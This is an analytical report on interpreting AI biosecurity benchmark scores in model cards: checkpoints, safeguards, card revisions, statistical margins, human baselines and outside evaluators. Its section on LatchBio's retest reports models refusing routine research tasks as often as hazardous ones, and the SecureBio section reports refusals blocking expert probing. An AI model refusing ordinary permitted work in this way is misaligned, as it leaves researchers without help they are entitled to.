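**Early checkpoints.** Outside evaluators need time to run their tests and write up the results, so they usually start before the model is final. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated configurations on November 6 and released the model on November 17. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the evaluators of Grok 4.20 had "an early version of the checkpoint".

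An early checkpoint can be stronger than the final model, so its score isn't always a safe minimum for the final model's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released, according to thezvi. The same could happen with biology if late training improved other skills at the expense of biology skills.

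A developer may test several checkpoints or variants and publish the best result. SecureBio's VCT scores for four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from about 59% to 62%, so publishing the highest instead of the lowest would raise the reported score by about three points.

Some of this difference can come from luck. Suppose five versions each have a 50% chance of answering each of VCT's 322 questions correctly. In a single run, chance would typically move a score by almost three points, and the highest of the five scores would average about 53%. SecureBio repeats the test at least ten times for each model, which would cut this advantage to about one point. Reporting the highest score is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but it is unfair to a competitor that published the score of one version.

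Developers can change a model or its filters without changing its name. SecureBio reran BioTIER, its test of biology refusals, on models that were already public. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the hazardous prompts to refusing 74%, and almost all of its refusals became filter blocks. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% in early October 2026 to about 80% a month later. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless questions, and Anthropic says it has been reducing false alarms from its filters.

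SecureBio attributes the changes in all three models to safeguards outside the model, so their knowledge of biology may not have changed at all.

**Names and weights.** Two names can also refer to the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.2, and GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra.

SpaceXAI is the most explicit of these developers about testing the final version. Its cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both state that results come from the "final deployed checkpoint" unless otherwise noted, and the Grok 4.6 card notes an exception for an engineering trial that used an earlier checkpoint. The statement covers the model's weights but not its safeguards, which were off for the biology tests, and it applies only to the model as it was when SpaceXAI wrote the card.

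### Two versions of the Grok 4.5 card

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14, and SpaceXAI published a revision dated July 20. The two versions describe the biology tests differently:

| | July 14 | July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| General statement on safeguards in the biology section | None | Off, unless otherwise stated |
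| WMDP | Safeguards on | No separate statement |
| BixBench | Production safeguards on | No separate statement |
| VCT | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| WMDP, biology and chemistry | 90.9% and 87.3% | 90.9% and 87.3% |
| LAB-Bench | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| BixBench score | 93.8% | 93.8% |

SpaceXAI does not list the changes in the revised card, so readers can find them only by comparing the two versions line by line. It changed its description of the WMDP and BixBench runs from safeguards on to safeguards off, yet no score changed by even a tenth of a point.

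SpaceXAI may have run the tests without safeguards from the start and then corrected a wrong description. This seems the most likely explanation, since the Grok 4.6 card repeats the Grok 4.5 scores on VCT, WMDP and the other tests and describes them as unrestricted. SpaceXAI may instead have changed the description without checking how each test had run. In that case, some scores could be too low, because refusals would have counted against the model. It may also have run the tests again, but six results would be unlikely to match to one decimal place unless the model's answers had almost no randomness.

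The revision also shows how much safeguards can distort a comparison with competitors. On CyberGym, a computer security test, the July 14 card gave Grok 4.5 a score of 80.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0%, because Claude had refused every task. In the July 20 card, SpaceXAI used competitors' published results without safeguards where it could. Claude's score rose to 78.1%, which cut Grok's lead to about two points, although neither model had changed.

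A revised card can introduce errors. One revision lowered Grok 4.5's reported score on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, from 85.3% to 38.4% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures are identical to the two models' scores on RelBench, a database test in the same card, so SpaceXAI probably copied the wrong numbers. The August card for Grok 4.6 lists Grok 4.5's score as 85.3% again.

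The August card has a changelog, which makes it much easier to check. An entry for August 17 lists corrected results for "LAB", which is the card's abbreviation for the Legal Agent Benchmark, not the biology benchmark LAB-Bench. The changelog lists no corrections to the biology scores.

### The LatchBio retest of Grok 4.6

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. Across 16 model-harness pairings, refusal rates on the routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, and many pairings refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026), the paper on the same test, reports that most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model began reasoning about the task.

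LatchBio tested Grok 4.6 again after its release and found a significant improvement over the versions it tested earlier. The newer version was the only model to score above 50% on both refusing hidden hazards and completing routine work with every harness LatchBio used. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) announced the results on September 1, 20 days after the date on the Grok 4.6 card.

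LatchBio doesn't explain what had changed. Its post has no scores for the earlier versions, which may have been pre-release copies or earlier forms of the public model. The post reports that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself, so a new filter probably isn't the cause. SpaceXAI may have trained the model further or rewritten its standing instructions. LatchBio calls the newer version a "checkpoint", which suggests new weights, though it may have used the word loosely.

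If the weights did change, SpaceXAI's biology scores from August are for a model that users could no longer get in September. LatchBio found that the stronger refusals had not harmed performance on its other biology tests, so a large fall in knowledge seems unlikely. But a small change in either direction is possible, and only rerunning VCT on the current model would reveal it.

The two organisations also used different settings. SpaceXAI reports its biology scores at "high" effort, while LatchBio generally ran models at the highest effort available and in several harnesses. LatchBio's results therefore could not be used to check the scores in the card, even if the model had stayed the same.

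### Questions to put to a card

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the exact version they tested, the active safeguards, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and any results under other conditions. Their standard is a good basis for a reader's own questions, and each missing answer has a consequence:

| Question | If the developer doesn't say |
|---|---|
| Which version did it test, and is this the released one? | The public model may be better or worse than the score suggests |
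| Which safeguards were on? | A low score may come from refusals |
| What reasoning effort did it use, and was a higher level available? | The model may do better with more effort |
| Did the model have tools or web search, and in which harness? | Scores from other cards may not be comparable |
| How many attempts did the model get, and how did the developer combine them? | The score may be far above what one attempt would give |
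| Did the developer try several prompts or fine-tune the model? | The score may miss abilities that more work would bring out |
| Is the score from one version or the best of several? | The score may be a few points too high for a fair comparison |
| When did the developer last revise the card, and what changed? | A saved copy may give a different description of the same score |

When a developer leaves out most of these details, the reported score is at best a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that scored 55% can answer that share of the questions under some conditions, but someone might get 65% with more effort. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in models long after release.

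A score isn't even a reliable lower bound on what a user would get unless the reader can rule out several things that could inflate it. The rule for counting attempts or refusals may have been generous, the answers may have been in the training data or available through web search, or the tested version may have been an early checkpoint stronger than the released model.

If each score is only a minimum, the scores can't show which model is more capable. Grok 4.6 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on VCT, but GPT-6 Astra could still be the more capable of the two. This matters most when a developer uses a low score to argue that its model is safe, because that argument holds only if the developer tried hard to get a high score.

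## Whether a gap between scores is real and what it says about risk

Two equally capable models can get different scores on the same test by luck. Readers need to know how large a gap luck alone can produce before treating a gap as a real difference between models. Developers have given very different answers to the separate question of whether a real gap means more danger.

### Luck in the runs and luck in the questions

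A model's answers vary randomly, so it may score 52% one day and 51% the next on identical questions. Averaging several runs reduces this variation.

A model's score also depends on which questions happen to be on the test. SecureBio's virologists could have written a different set of 322 questions that were just as good, and any model would have scored somewhat higher or lower on them. Repeating the test doesn't remove this variation, because the questions stay the same.

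For a test with n questions on which a model scores p, the typical size of the error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 50% on 322 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or 5.5 points in either direction. The margin on a gap between two models is wider, because luck could have pushed one score up and the other down. The table gives both margins for scores near 50%, treating the two models' results as independent.

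| Test | Questions | Margin on one score | Margin on a gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, first published version | 322 | ±5.5 points | ±7.7 points |
| VCT-V2 | 279 | ±5.9 | ±8.3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | ±7.8 | ±11.1 |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's open-ended version | 108 | ±9.4 | ±13.3 |
| VCT, text questions only | 101 | ±9.8 | ±13.8 |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | ±10.0 | ±14.1 |
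| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60 | ±12.7 | ±17.9 |

The margins shrink as scores move away from 50%. A score of 90% on 1,520 WMDP biology questions has a margin of about 1.5 points. The true margin for VCT may be a little wider than the formula gives, because several questions often come from the same virologist and may resemble each other.

Small tests are most likely to mislead when a score is near a threshold. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, above OpenAI's 80% threshold, on what is probably the 60-question test in the last row. The margin of error at that score is about nine points, so the model could easily have scored below the threshold on a different 60 questions.

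### What a margin of ±0.3 covers

SecureBio measured a VCT score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for the pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 it tested, from at least ten runs. The ±0.3 doesn't cover all the uncertainty in the score, so it isn't enough to show that a one-point lead over this model is real.

The standard error of 0.3 points is far too small to include uncertainty from the choice of questions. A test would need about 28,000 questions to bring that uncertainty down to 0.3 points. On World-Class Biology, every model got the same 96 questions, so the choice of questions alone would give each score a margin of around ten points. The published margins were 0.6 points for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, 0.8 for GPT-5.2, 1.0 for GPT-5.4 and 3.8 for GPT-5.2 Pro. These figures must describe how much the runs varied.

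A margin of ±0.3 is fair for the model's performance on these 322 questions, but the margin for its skill at virology troubleshooting in general is still more than five points. The formula above covers chance variation from both the choice of questions and the differences between runs, for a single run. Averaging ten runs removes most of the variation between runs, but here there was little to remove. If ±0.3 is the standard error of a ten-run average, single runs differed by about one point, and the margin from the questions alone is ±5.1.

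Many cards give no margin of error. Of the three cards from spring 2025 that Reed and colleagues examined, only Google DeepMind's had labelled confidence intervals for VCT. SpaceXAI gives no margin of error for Grok 4.6's biology scores, and readers can't estimate one for VCT without knowing the number of questions.

### Comparing answers question by question

When two models take the same test, part of the luck cancels out, because questions that happen to be unusually hard are usually hard for both models. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

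Suppose model A gets 167 of 322 questions right (52%) and model B gets 148 (46%). The gap of about six points is within the 7.7-point margin in the table, so the totals alone don't show which model is better. The table below gives two ways the same totals could arise.

| | Models that mostly agree | Models that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 133 | 87 |
| Only A right | 34 | 80 |
| Only B right | 15 | 61 |
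| Both wrong | 140 | 94 |
| Gap | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Margin on the gap | ±4.2 | ±7.2 |

If b is the number of questions that only A got right and c the number that only B got right, the margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the first case A's lead is probably real, because a split at least as uneven as 34 to 15 would happen only about 1% of the time if the models were equally good. In the second case the lead could easily be luck. A developer could publish b and c without revealing any questions, and those two numbers would often be more useful than reporting the scores to another decimal place.

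SpaceXAI reports VCT scores of 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and 67.4% for Grok 4.6, and calls the change "a small VCT uptick". On 322 questions, that is about six more correct answers. The gain would be just statistically significant by the usual standard if Grok 4.6 got six questions right that Grok 4.5 got wrong and lost none, but not if it gained seven and lost one. Unless the two models got almost exactly the same questions right, the scores are compatible with no improvement.

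The meaning of a gap also depends on which questions produce it. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. A model that gained five points on those tasks may have changed more than its total score suggests.

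### Human scores in the wrong place

Many cards set a model's score beside a human one, and the human figure for VCT is usually 22.1%. SecureBio got this average by asking each virologist only questions in the areas they had named as their own. o3 got 43.8% on all 322 questions, so the 21.7-point gap compares scores on two different sets of questions. Virologists would probably do worse outside their fields, which would make the gap on the full test larger, but the questions in their own fields might also have been harder than average.

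SecureBio avoids the problem by comparing the model with each virologist on the questions that virologist answered. On that measure o3 beat 94% of the virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81%, and a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%.

These percentiles have their own weaknesses. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint beat every expert who took VCT, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had before it, so the percentile can no longer show progress on that test. An expert who answers few questions can also get an extreme score. SecureBio reports that on World-Class Biology, one expert who answered only two questions outscored the checkpoint.

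The virologists' low average is partly due to how SecureBio wrote the answer key. Each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio found that individual experts matched the consensus less often than it had expected. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contains a lot of expert opinion. A model that outscores the experts on VCT is therefore better at predicting what a group of experts would agree on. This is useful to someone with a failed experiment, but it is not quite the same as being better at lab work.

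The most serious mistake is to mix formats, because people, like models, do much better on single-select questions.

| Comparison | o3 | Virologists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both single-select | 59% | 40% | 19 points |
| Both multiple-response | 43.8% | 22.1% | 22 points |
| Model single-select, people multiple-response | 59% | 22.1% | 37 points |

The mixed comparison nearly doubles the model's lead. Reed and colleagues had this problem when they added human scores to a chart from the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. They had only the multiple-response figure for people, while Google DeepMind had used single-select questions, and they warned readers about the difference in the caption. xAI's Grok 4 card had a different mismatch, comparing a score on text questions with the 22.1%, which presumably came from questions with images as well.

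Developers also set expert baselines differently. AI Frontiers uses average expert scores, such as 60% on WMDP, while OpenAI's ProtocolQA threshold is the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile. On VCT, a model that scored 25% would beat the average virologist but fall below OpenAI's 31% threshold.

### Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.5 through all five checks

The table applies the five checks to SpaceXAI's 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and SecureBio's 52.0% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, which seem to give a clear ranking.

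| Check | Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | GPT-5.5 checkpoint (SecureBio) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same test | VCT | VCT | Passes |
| 2. Same questions and scoring | Text and images; no number of questions, answer format or scoring rule | 322 questions, multiple-response | No answer possible |
| 3. Same treatment of refusals | Production safeguards off; no refusal rate | Content filter off; no refusals | No answer possible, but probably minor |
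| 4. Comparable settings and version | "High" effort, with "xhigh" available; final version; number of runs not given | "Xhigh" effort; pre-release version; at least ten runs | Fails |
| 5. Gap larger than chance | 67.4% | 52.0% | Passes |

**Check 2** is decisive. If SpaceXAI used the single-select format, that alone could explain its whole lead, as the results for o1 and o3 suggest. xAI's version of the test may also produce higher scores than SecureBio's. xAI reported 60% for Grok 4 on the text questions in August 2025. Eight months later, SecureBio described 52.0% on the full test as the highest score of any model it had tested. SecureBio may not have tested Grok 4, and the text questions may be easier. Still, it seems more likely that xAI ran an easier version than that it was so far ahead of every other developer for eight months.

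**Check 3** matters less. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused nothing, so its raw and refusal-corrected scores are the same. Grok 4.6 may have refused some questions even with the production safeguards off. If SpaceXAI counted those refusals as wrong answers, the reported scores understate Grok's lead. If it left them out, the scores overstate the lead, but Grok would have had to refuse about 23% of the questions for its raw score to fall to 52%.

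**Check 4** fails because both effort and version differ. The difference in effort probably helped GPT-5.5, so it can't explain why Grok is ahead. SecureBio tested a checkpoint from early April 2026, not the released model, which would limit what a reader could conclude even if everything else matched.

The 15.4-point gap comfortably passes **Check 5**. For two scores at these levels, the margin on the gap is about 7.5 points if both tests had 322 questions, and 10.6 points if SpaceXAI used only the 101 text questions from the first version. The margin would reach 15.4 points only if SpaceXAI had used about 40 questions.

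The gap is too large to be luck, but it could come from the way the two organisations ran the test rather than from the models, so these scores don't show that Grok 4.6 knows more practical virology than GPT-5.5. To find out, one evaluator would have to run both models under the same rules, as the researcher Lennart Justen did with earlier models on several biology tests.

### From a score to a claim about danger

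Even if a gap passes every check, the reader still needs to know what the higher score means for risk, and developers usually define dangerous capability in words. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the industry's consensus threshold as a model that could significantly help non-experts create biological threats, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum advises companies to use the threshold mainly to decide whether they need further assessment or more safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would contribute to carrying out particular threat scenarios, and distinguishes high-skilled attackers from low-skilled ones. Neither definition includes a test score, so each developer has to decide what a score implies.

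In spring 2025, three developers had models that beat the average virologist on VCT, but they drew different conclusions about risk. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known threats. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and needed stronger safeguards, but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need them.

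### Stein-Perlman's critique

These conclusions may all have been correct, but Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that readers had no way to tell. His main complaint was that the companies reported strong results and then called their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman reviews the companies in turn. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model matched or clearly beat experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation. These results seem to point towards dangerous capability, and OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded otherwise. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores. A reader couldn't tell whether the company thought Gemini was weaker than an expert or that even an expert-level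 model would be safe. Anthropic printed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its decision depended on. He calls two of them absurd, including the fivefold threshold for the uplift trial.

Anthropic had also said that its LAB-Bench evaluation was saturated for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and could no longer rule out danger. Stein-Perlman notes that the Claude 4 card reports the test again without mentioning this.

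Stein-Perlman also complains that companies test their models badly and so underestimate them. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind raised one score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's computer security tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these examples because they were bad, and none of them concerns biology. They show that large errors happen, but not how common they are in biology tests.

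Reed and colleagues independently support the main complaint. None of the three cards they examined specified what result would have disproved its conclusion about capability.

The best reply is that expert-level scores don't imply danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that information is only an early step towards a biological attack. The attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and a model that answers every question correctly provides neither the materials nor the laboratory. The paper also reviews the trials available at the time. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for people with a language model over people with only the internet.

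Those trials used models that are now very old, and a trial with 45 participants could miss a moderate effect. The general argument has held up better. In the later laboratory trial by Active Site, AI helped novices less than experts had predicted from test scores. When Claude first passed the expert level on VCT, Anthropic's researchers similarly wrote that it could not yet do science on its own at an expert level.

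A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post used the same reasoning to defend very high thresholds. Existing tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or to learn as it works, which may be why models that score very well are less useful in practice. If so, a developer would need to see extremely high scores before worrying. But the commenter couldn't see why Anthropic would treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

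This reply gives good reasons to think that the companies' conclusions were right, but their reports are still inadequate. If expert-level scores are weak evidence about danger, a developer that publishes them as evidence of safety should explain that and identify the evidence it did rely on. Stein-Perlman asks for this and notes that it would take the companies little effort, while better elicitation and outside accountability would take more.

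OpenAI has since gone some way towards meeting the request by printing indicative thresholds in its GPT-6 Astra card.

### Relying on safeguards instead

Until spring 2025, companies mostly argued that their models were safe because the models lacked dangerous abilities. By the end of August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. Their case for safety now depended on blocking dangerous requests and keeping thieves from copying the models' weights.

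This change makes small gaps between knowledge scores less important. Once a developer accepts that its model may be dangerous, a score of 67% instead of 52% doesn't necessarily change the protections its policy requires. To compare the risk from two such models, a reader would learn more from how often each one answers dangerous requests, how well its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them, and how well the company protects its weights. Scores still matter a great deal for models with public weights, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

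xAI's thresholds show how confusing the combination of the two arguments can be. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, lists VCT, WMDP and BioLP-bench among its tests but sets no limit on any of them. Its only numerical threshold for biology and chemistry is that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. That is a limit on refusals, so a model could get every VCT question right and still meet it. xAI wrote that it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks.

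xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30, six weeks before the Grok 4.6 card. Its sections on biological and chemical risk and on deciding whether a risk is acceptable mention risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". They give no score that would count as too high.

Without such a score, readers can't check SpaceXAI's claim in the card that Grok 4.6 falls below the framework's thresholds. Grok's 67.4% on VCT is more than twice OpenAI's threshold, although the two companies may have run different versions of the test. SpaceXAI also infers that the model would give limited practical help to "an already-trained actor". But the industry's consensus threshold is about non-experts, and a trained virologist may gain little from a model that would help a novice a great deal.

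SpaceXAI has more convincing evidence for the argument from safeguards. In the same card, it reports that Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in its internal biology set, which would meet the old limit of one answered request in twenty if the limit applied to that set. On BioUseBench, the model refused 90.7% of the most severe requests, so it answered about one in eleven, which would exceed the limit. Those requests are not openly malicious, so SpaceXAI may never have meant the limit to cover them. In its September post, SpaceXAI also describes refusal training, filters that reject harmful requests before they reach the model, and monitoring after release.

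Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside, and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. Readers could check SpaceXAI's claim about Grok 4.6 if the company published the highest VCT score it would describe as below the threshold and the version of the test that limit applies to.

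## What outside evaluators and trackers can compare

Some outside organisations run models from several developers through the same tests. Only this can show which of two models, such as Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.5, has more biosecurity knowledge. Other organisations collect the scores that developers publish, or rate how well each developer tests its models and reports the results.

### Justen's study of 27 models

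Lennart Justen ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times per test for each model. The tests cover molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity. Justen published the results in May 2025 in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*.

On the text-only part of VCT, the best score rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. If the experts scored the usual 22.1%, o3 got about 44%, and the best model at the start of the period got 11% or less. Several models also matched or beat experts on CloningScenarios and on the biology parts of WMDP and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

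Justen also tested whether asking a model to reason step by step before answering improves its score. Contrary to expectations, it made little difference, but the extended reasoning built into o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did raise scores. This suggests that when comparing two model cards, a difference in reasoning effort matters more than whether the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, at least on tests like these.

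Scores levelled off well below 100% on three of the tests: the biology parts of WMDP and MMLU (a test of general academic knowledge), and PubMedQA (which asks about medical research papers). Justen takes this as a sign that the tests are saturated and that their answer keys contain errors.

Wrong answers in the key limit how high a model can score through knowledge alone. If the key is wrong on 10% of the questions, a model that always gives the true answer will score about 90%, and a developer that set its warning level at 95% would never get a warning from that model. A model that had memorised the published key would score 100%. So on a public test with a known ceiling, a score far above the ceiling is more likely to mean leaked answers than exceptional knowledge. The Grok models' scores of 87% to 91% on WMDP biology would fit a ceiling of around 90%, though they don't prove there is one.

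The study's rankings are more reliable than any a reader could assemble from model cards, because one person ran all the tests. But its newest models are from April 2025, and developers have since replaced them all. The text-only part of VCT also has only about 100 questions, so the study is much stronger evidence for a fourfold rise in scores than for one model's five-point lead over another.

### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

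SecureBio also runs the same tests on models from many developers, and it sometimes gets access to a model before its release. From April 2 to April 9, 2026, it had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter off. SecureBio ran its question tests on the newer checkpoint and compared the results with those of leading models, including some with public weights.

The comparisons with other models varied a lot in quality:

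| Part of the assessment | Result for the newer checkpoint | What SecureBio could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0%, no refusals | Highest score of any model it had tested |
| Molecular biology test | 56.2%, no refusals | Highest among models that answered more than half the questions |
| ABC-Bench, three tasks with software tools | Matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three | Strong, but not the best on any task |
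| ABLE, nine protein design tasks | Level with leading models when refused attempts are left out | Little, because the checkpoint refused most attempts on the majority of tasks |
| BioTIER, harmless prompts | Answered about as many as GPT-5.4 | The two models are similarly usable |
| BioTIER, prompts a model should refuse | Refused fewer than GPT-5.4 | Nothing clear, because GPT-5.4 had its filters on |

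SecureBio ran the tests in every row of the table, so the weak results have other causes. On ABLE, the checkpoint refused so many questions that too few answers were left to judge. On BioTIER, SecureBio compared a model without filters to one with them. Using a single evaluator removes many of the differences between model cards, but the evaluator still has to get each model in the same state.

On ABC-Bench, SecureBio held test conditions constant by giving every model the same agent software, programming tools and ten attempts per task. It published results both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out. On ABLE, the checkpoint got at least 20 attempts and the other models got ten. This shouldn't favour the checkpoint, since SecureBio reports the average score, not the best, but it makes the checkpoint's average more precise.

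Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints. They judged the models' scientific reasoning to be strong, and found that one checkpoint interpreted figures from an unpublished study more completely than GPT-5.4 did. That checkpoint also misread a paper and repeated the mistake until someone pointed it out. In two of the experts' fields of virology, the models refused so often that the experts couldn't find the limits of the models' knowledge. SecureBio writes that different safeguards made it difficult to compare the models directly with GPT-5.4 in this exercise too.

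SecureBio has a dashboard that tracks leading models over time on a range of biology tests, including some that other organisations built. Cai showed a chart from it in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's research. Scores were rising on all the tests, and many of the tests were close to saturated. A table of these results, with refusal rates and settings beside each score, would be more useful for ranking models than any collection of model cards.

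### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's own rules

SecureBio follows a standard called AEF-1, which it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio describes how it applies the standard:

- It tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and also asks for versions without filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received, and whether its access was too limited to assess something important.
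- It may ask a company to cover the cost of the tests, but it discloses this and never accepts money that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information.
- It publishes the tests, software, tools and settings it used, along with its results and the dates of access.
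- It withholds hazardous details. Developers can't remove results because they are unfavourable, and SecureBio discloses whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

The rules on access and methods are the most useful for comparing scores because they give readers facts that many model cards leave out, such as whether the filter was on and how much reasoning effort the model used. The rules on money and independence make an evaluator less likely to soften a result. Readers still depend on SecureBio to follow its own rules, but they can check some of them, for example by looking for the settings in a report.

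SecureBio has added its own safeguards to keep its questions from leaking into training data. Companies may not train on any part of its tests. When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it doesn't share the answers, and it reports only overall scores so the developer can't work on particular questions. It also puts a distinctive string of text in its test files and searches for public copies of the questions.

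SecureBio also keeps some questions entirely to itself. It regularly compares models' scores on this holdout set with their scores on the shared questions, because a model trained on the shared questions would do worse on the holdout set.

Comparing scores on shared and holdout questions can reveal a large leak but may miss a small one. If a test has 250 shared questions and 70 holdout questions, and a model scores about 50% on both, the margin of error on the gap between the two scores is about 13 points. A ten-point gain from leaked questions could therefore be indistinguishable from chance. Testing several models helps because an unusually easy or hard holdout set would shift all their scores in the same direction, so a model whose gap differs from the others' would be more suspicious.

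### What government institutes publish

Government AI institutes also test models and must decide how much to disclose. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test, what it should reveal about a model, which risks it covers, and in what contexts the results apply. UK AISI describes the post as a case for maximum transparency, with an exception for sensitive material such as chemical and biological datasets. Publishing those datasets could help people misuse them, and models might train on them.

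Outside evaluators can keep their questions private and still publish a useful comparison, as long as every model answered the same questions and the results name the models. A chart of unnamed models can show how quickly the field is moving, but a reader with two model cards can't tell which results belong to those models. To check a developer's score against an institute's biology results, a reader first needs to know which model the institute tested, and then which version and safeguards.

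Institutes also have limited time and computing power. UK AISI reports that INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation, recommends that evaluators with few resources first work out which tests are relevant to a decision. This is sensible for a government, but it could leave gaps in a series of scores if an institute skips a test for some models.

### Trackers of published scores

Public trackers copy scores from developers' announcements into one table, but the tables for hazardous-knowledge tests can be almost empty. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* page ranked only one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, with 61.0%. The score came from xAI, and the page had no verified results. LLM Stats' page for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had 127 models.

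The LLM Stats page also reproduces the summary of the VCT paper, which gives o3's score as 43.8%, but o3 isn't in the ranking. A visitor could easily conclude that Grok 4.1 is 17 points better than o3, although xAI used only the text questions. LLM Stats labels VCT a text benchmark, but the summary describes the questions as multimodal, meaning that they combine text and images.

The LLM Stats ranking for VCT had only one entry in June 2026, although developers had published scores for several other models by then. A ranking with one entry is useless, but a longer one might have been more misleading, because some models have more than one published score. LLM Stats would have had to list o3 at either 59% or 43.8%, depending on whether it used OpenAI's number or SecureBio's, and Grok 4 at either 60% or 55%, since xAI has published both.

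### Evaluation Cards

A larger project, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), tries to solve this problem by recording how each score came about. Its public database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives 101,955 results). The database combines an existing community collection of test results with descriptions of the benchmarks and information about the models. It also matches different names for the same model, so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" don't appear as two models.

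Each score is classified at up to five levels: the family of related tests, any combined index it belongs to, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark, and the scoring rule. This would work well for VCT because it would put three scores in separate rankings. Grok 4's 60% would go under "text questions only", o3's 43.8% under the full test with exact-match scoring, and OpenAI's 59% under a different scoring rule.

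The database then attaches four kinds of information to the scores:

| Question | What Ghosh and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the report give the basic settings needed to run the test again? | 96.5% of results lack at least one |
| How well documented is the benchmark? | The typical benchmark has 10.7% of the information they looked for |
| Who reported the score? | For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party did |
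| Do different reports of the same result agree? | Where several organisations reported the same measure, 51.9% of the groups differed by more than 5% |

The last two rows matter most for comparing scores. When two organisations report the same model on the same measure, the database flags any gap above 5% and shows which settings differed, such as the number of worked examples in the prompt. About half of these groups (94 of 181) had such a gap, but the 181 groups are a tiny part of the database and may not be typical. Among the roughly 900 model and benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, 7.2% had a large gap.

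Most scores have no second report to check them against. Developers also disclose less than outsiders do. Ghosh and colleagues found 180 pairs that both a developer and an outside party had reported. The developers' reports included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of them on average.

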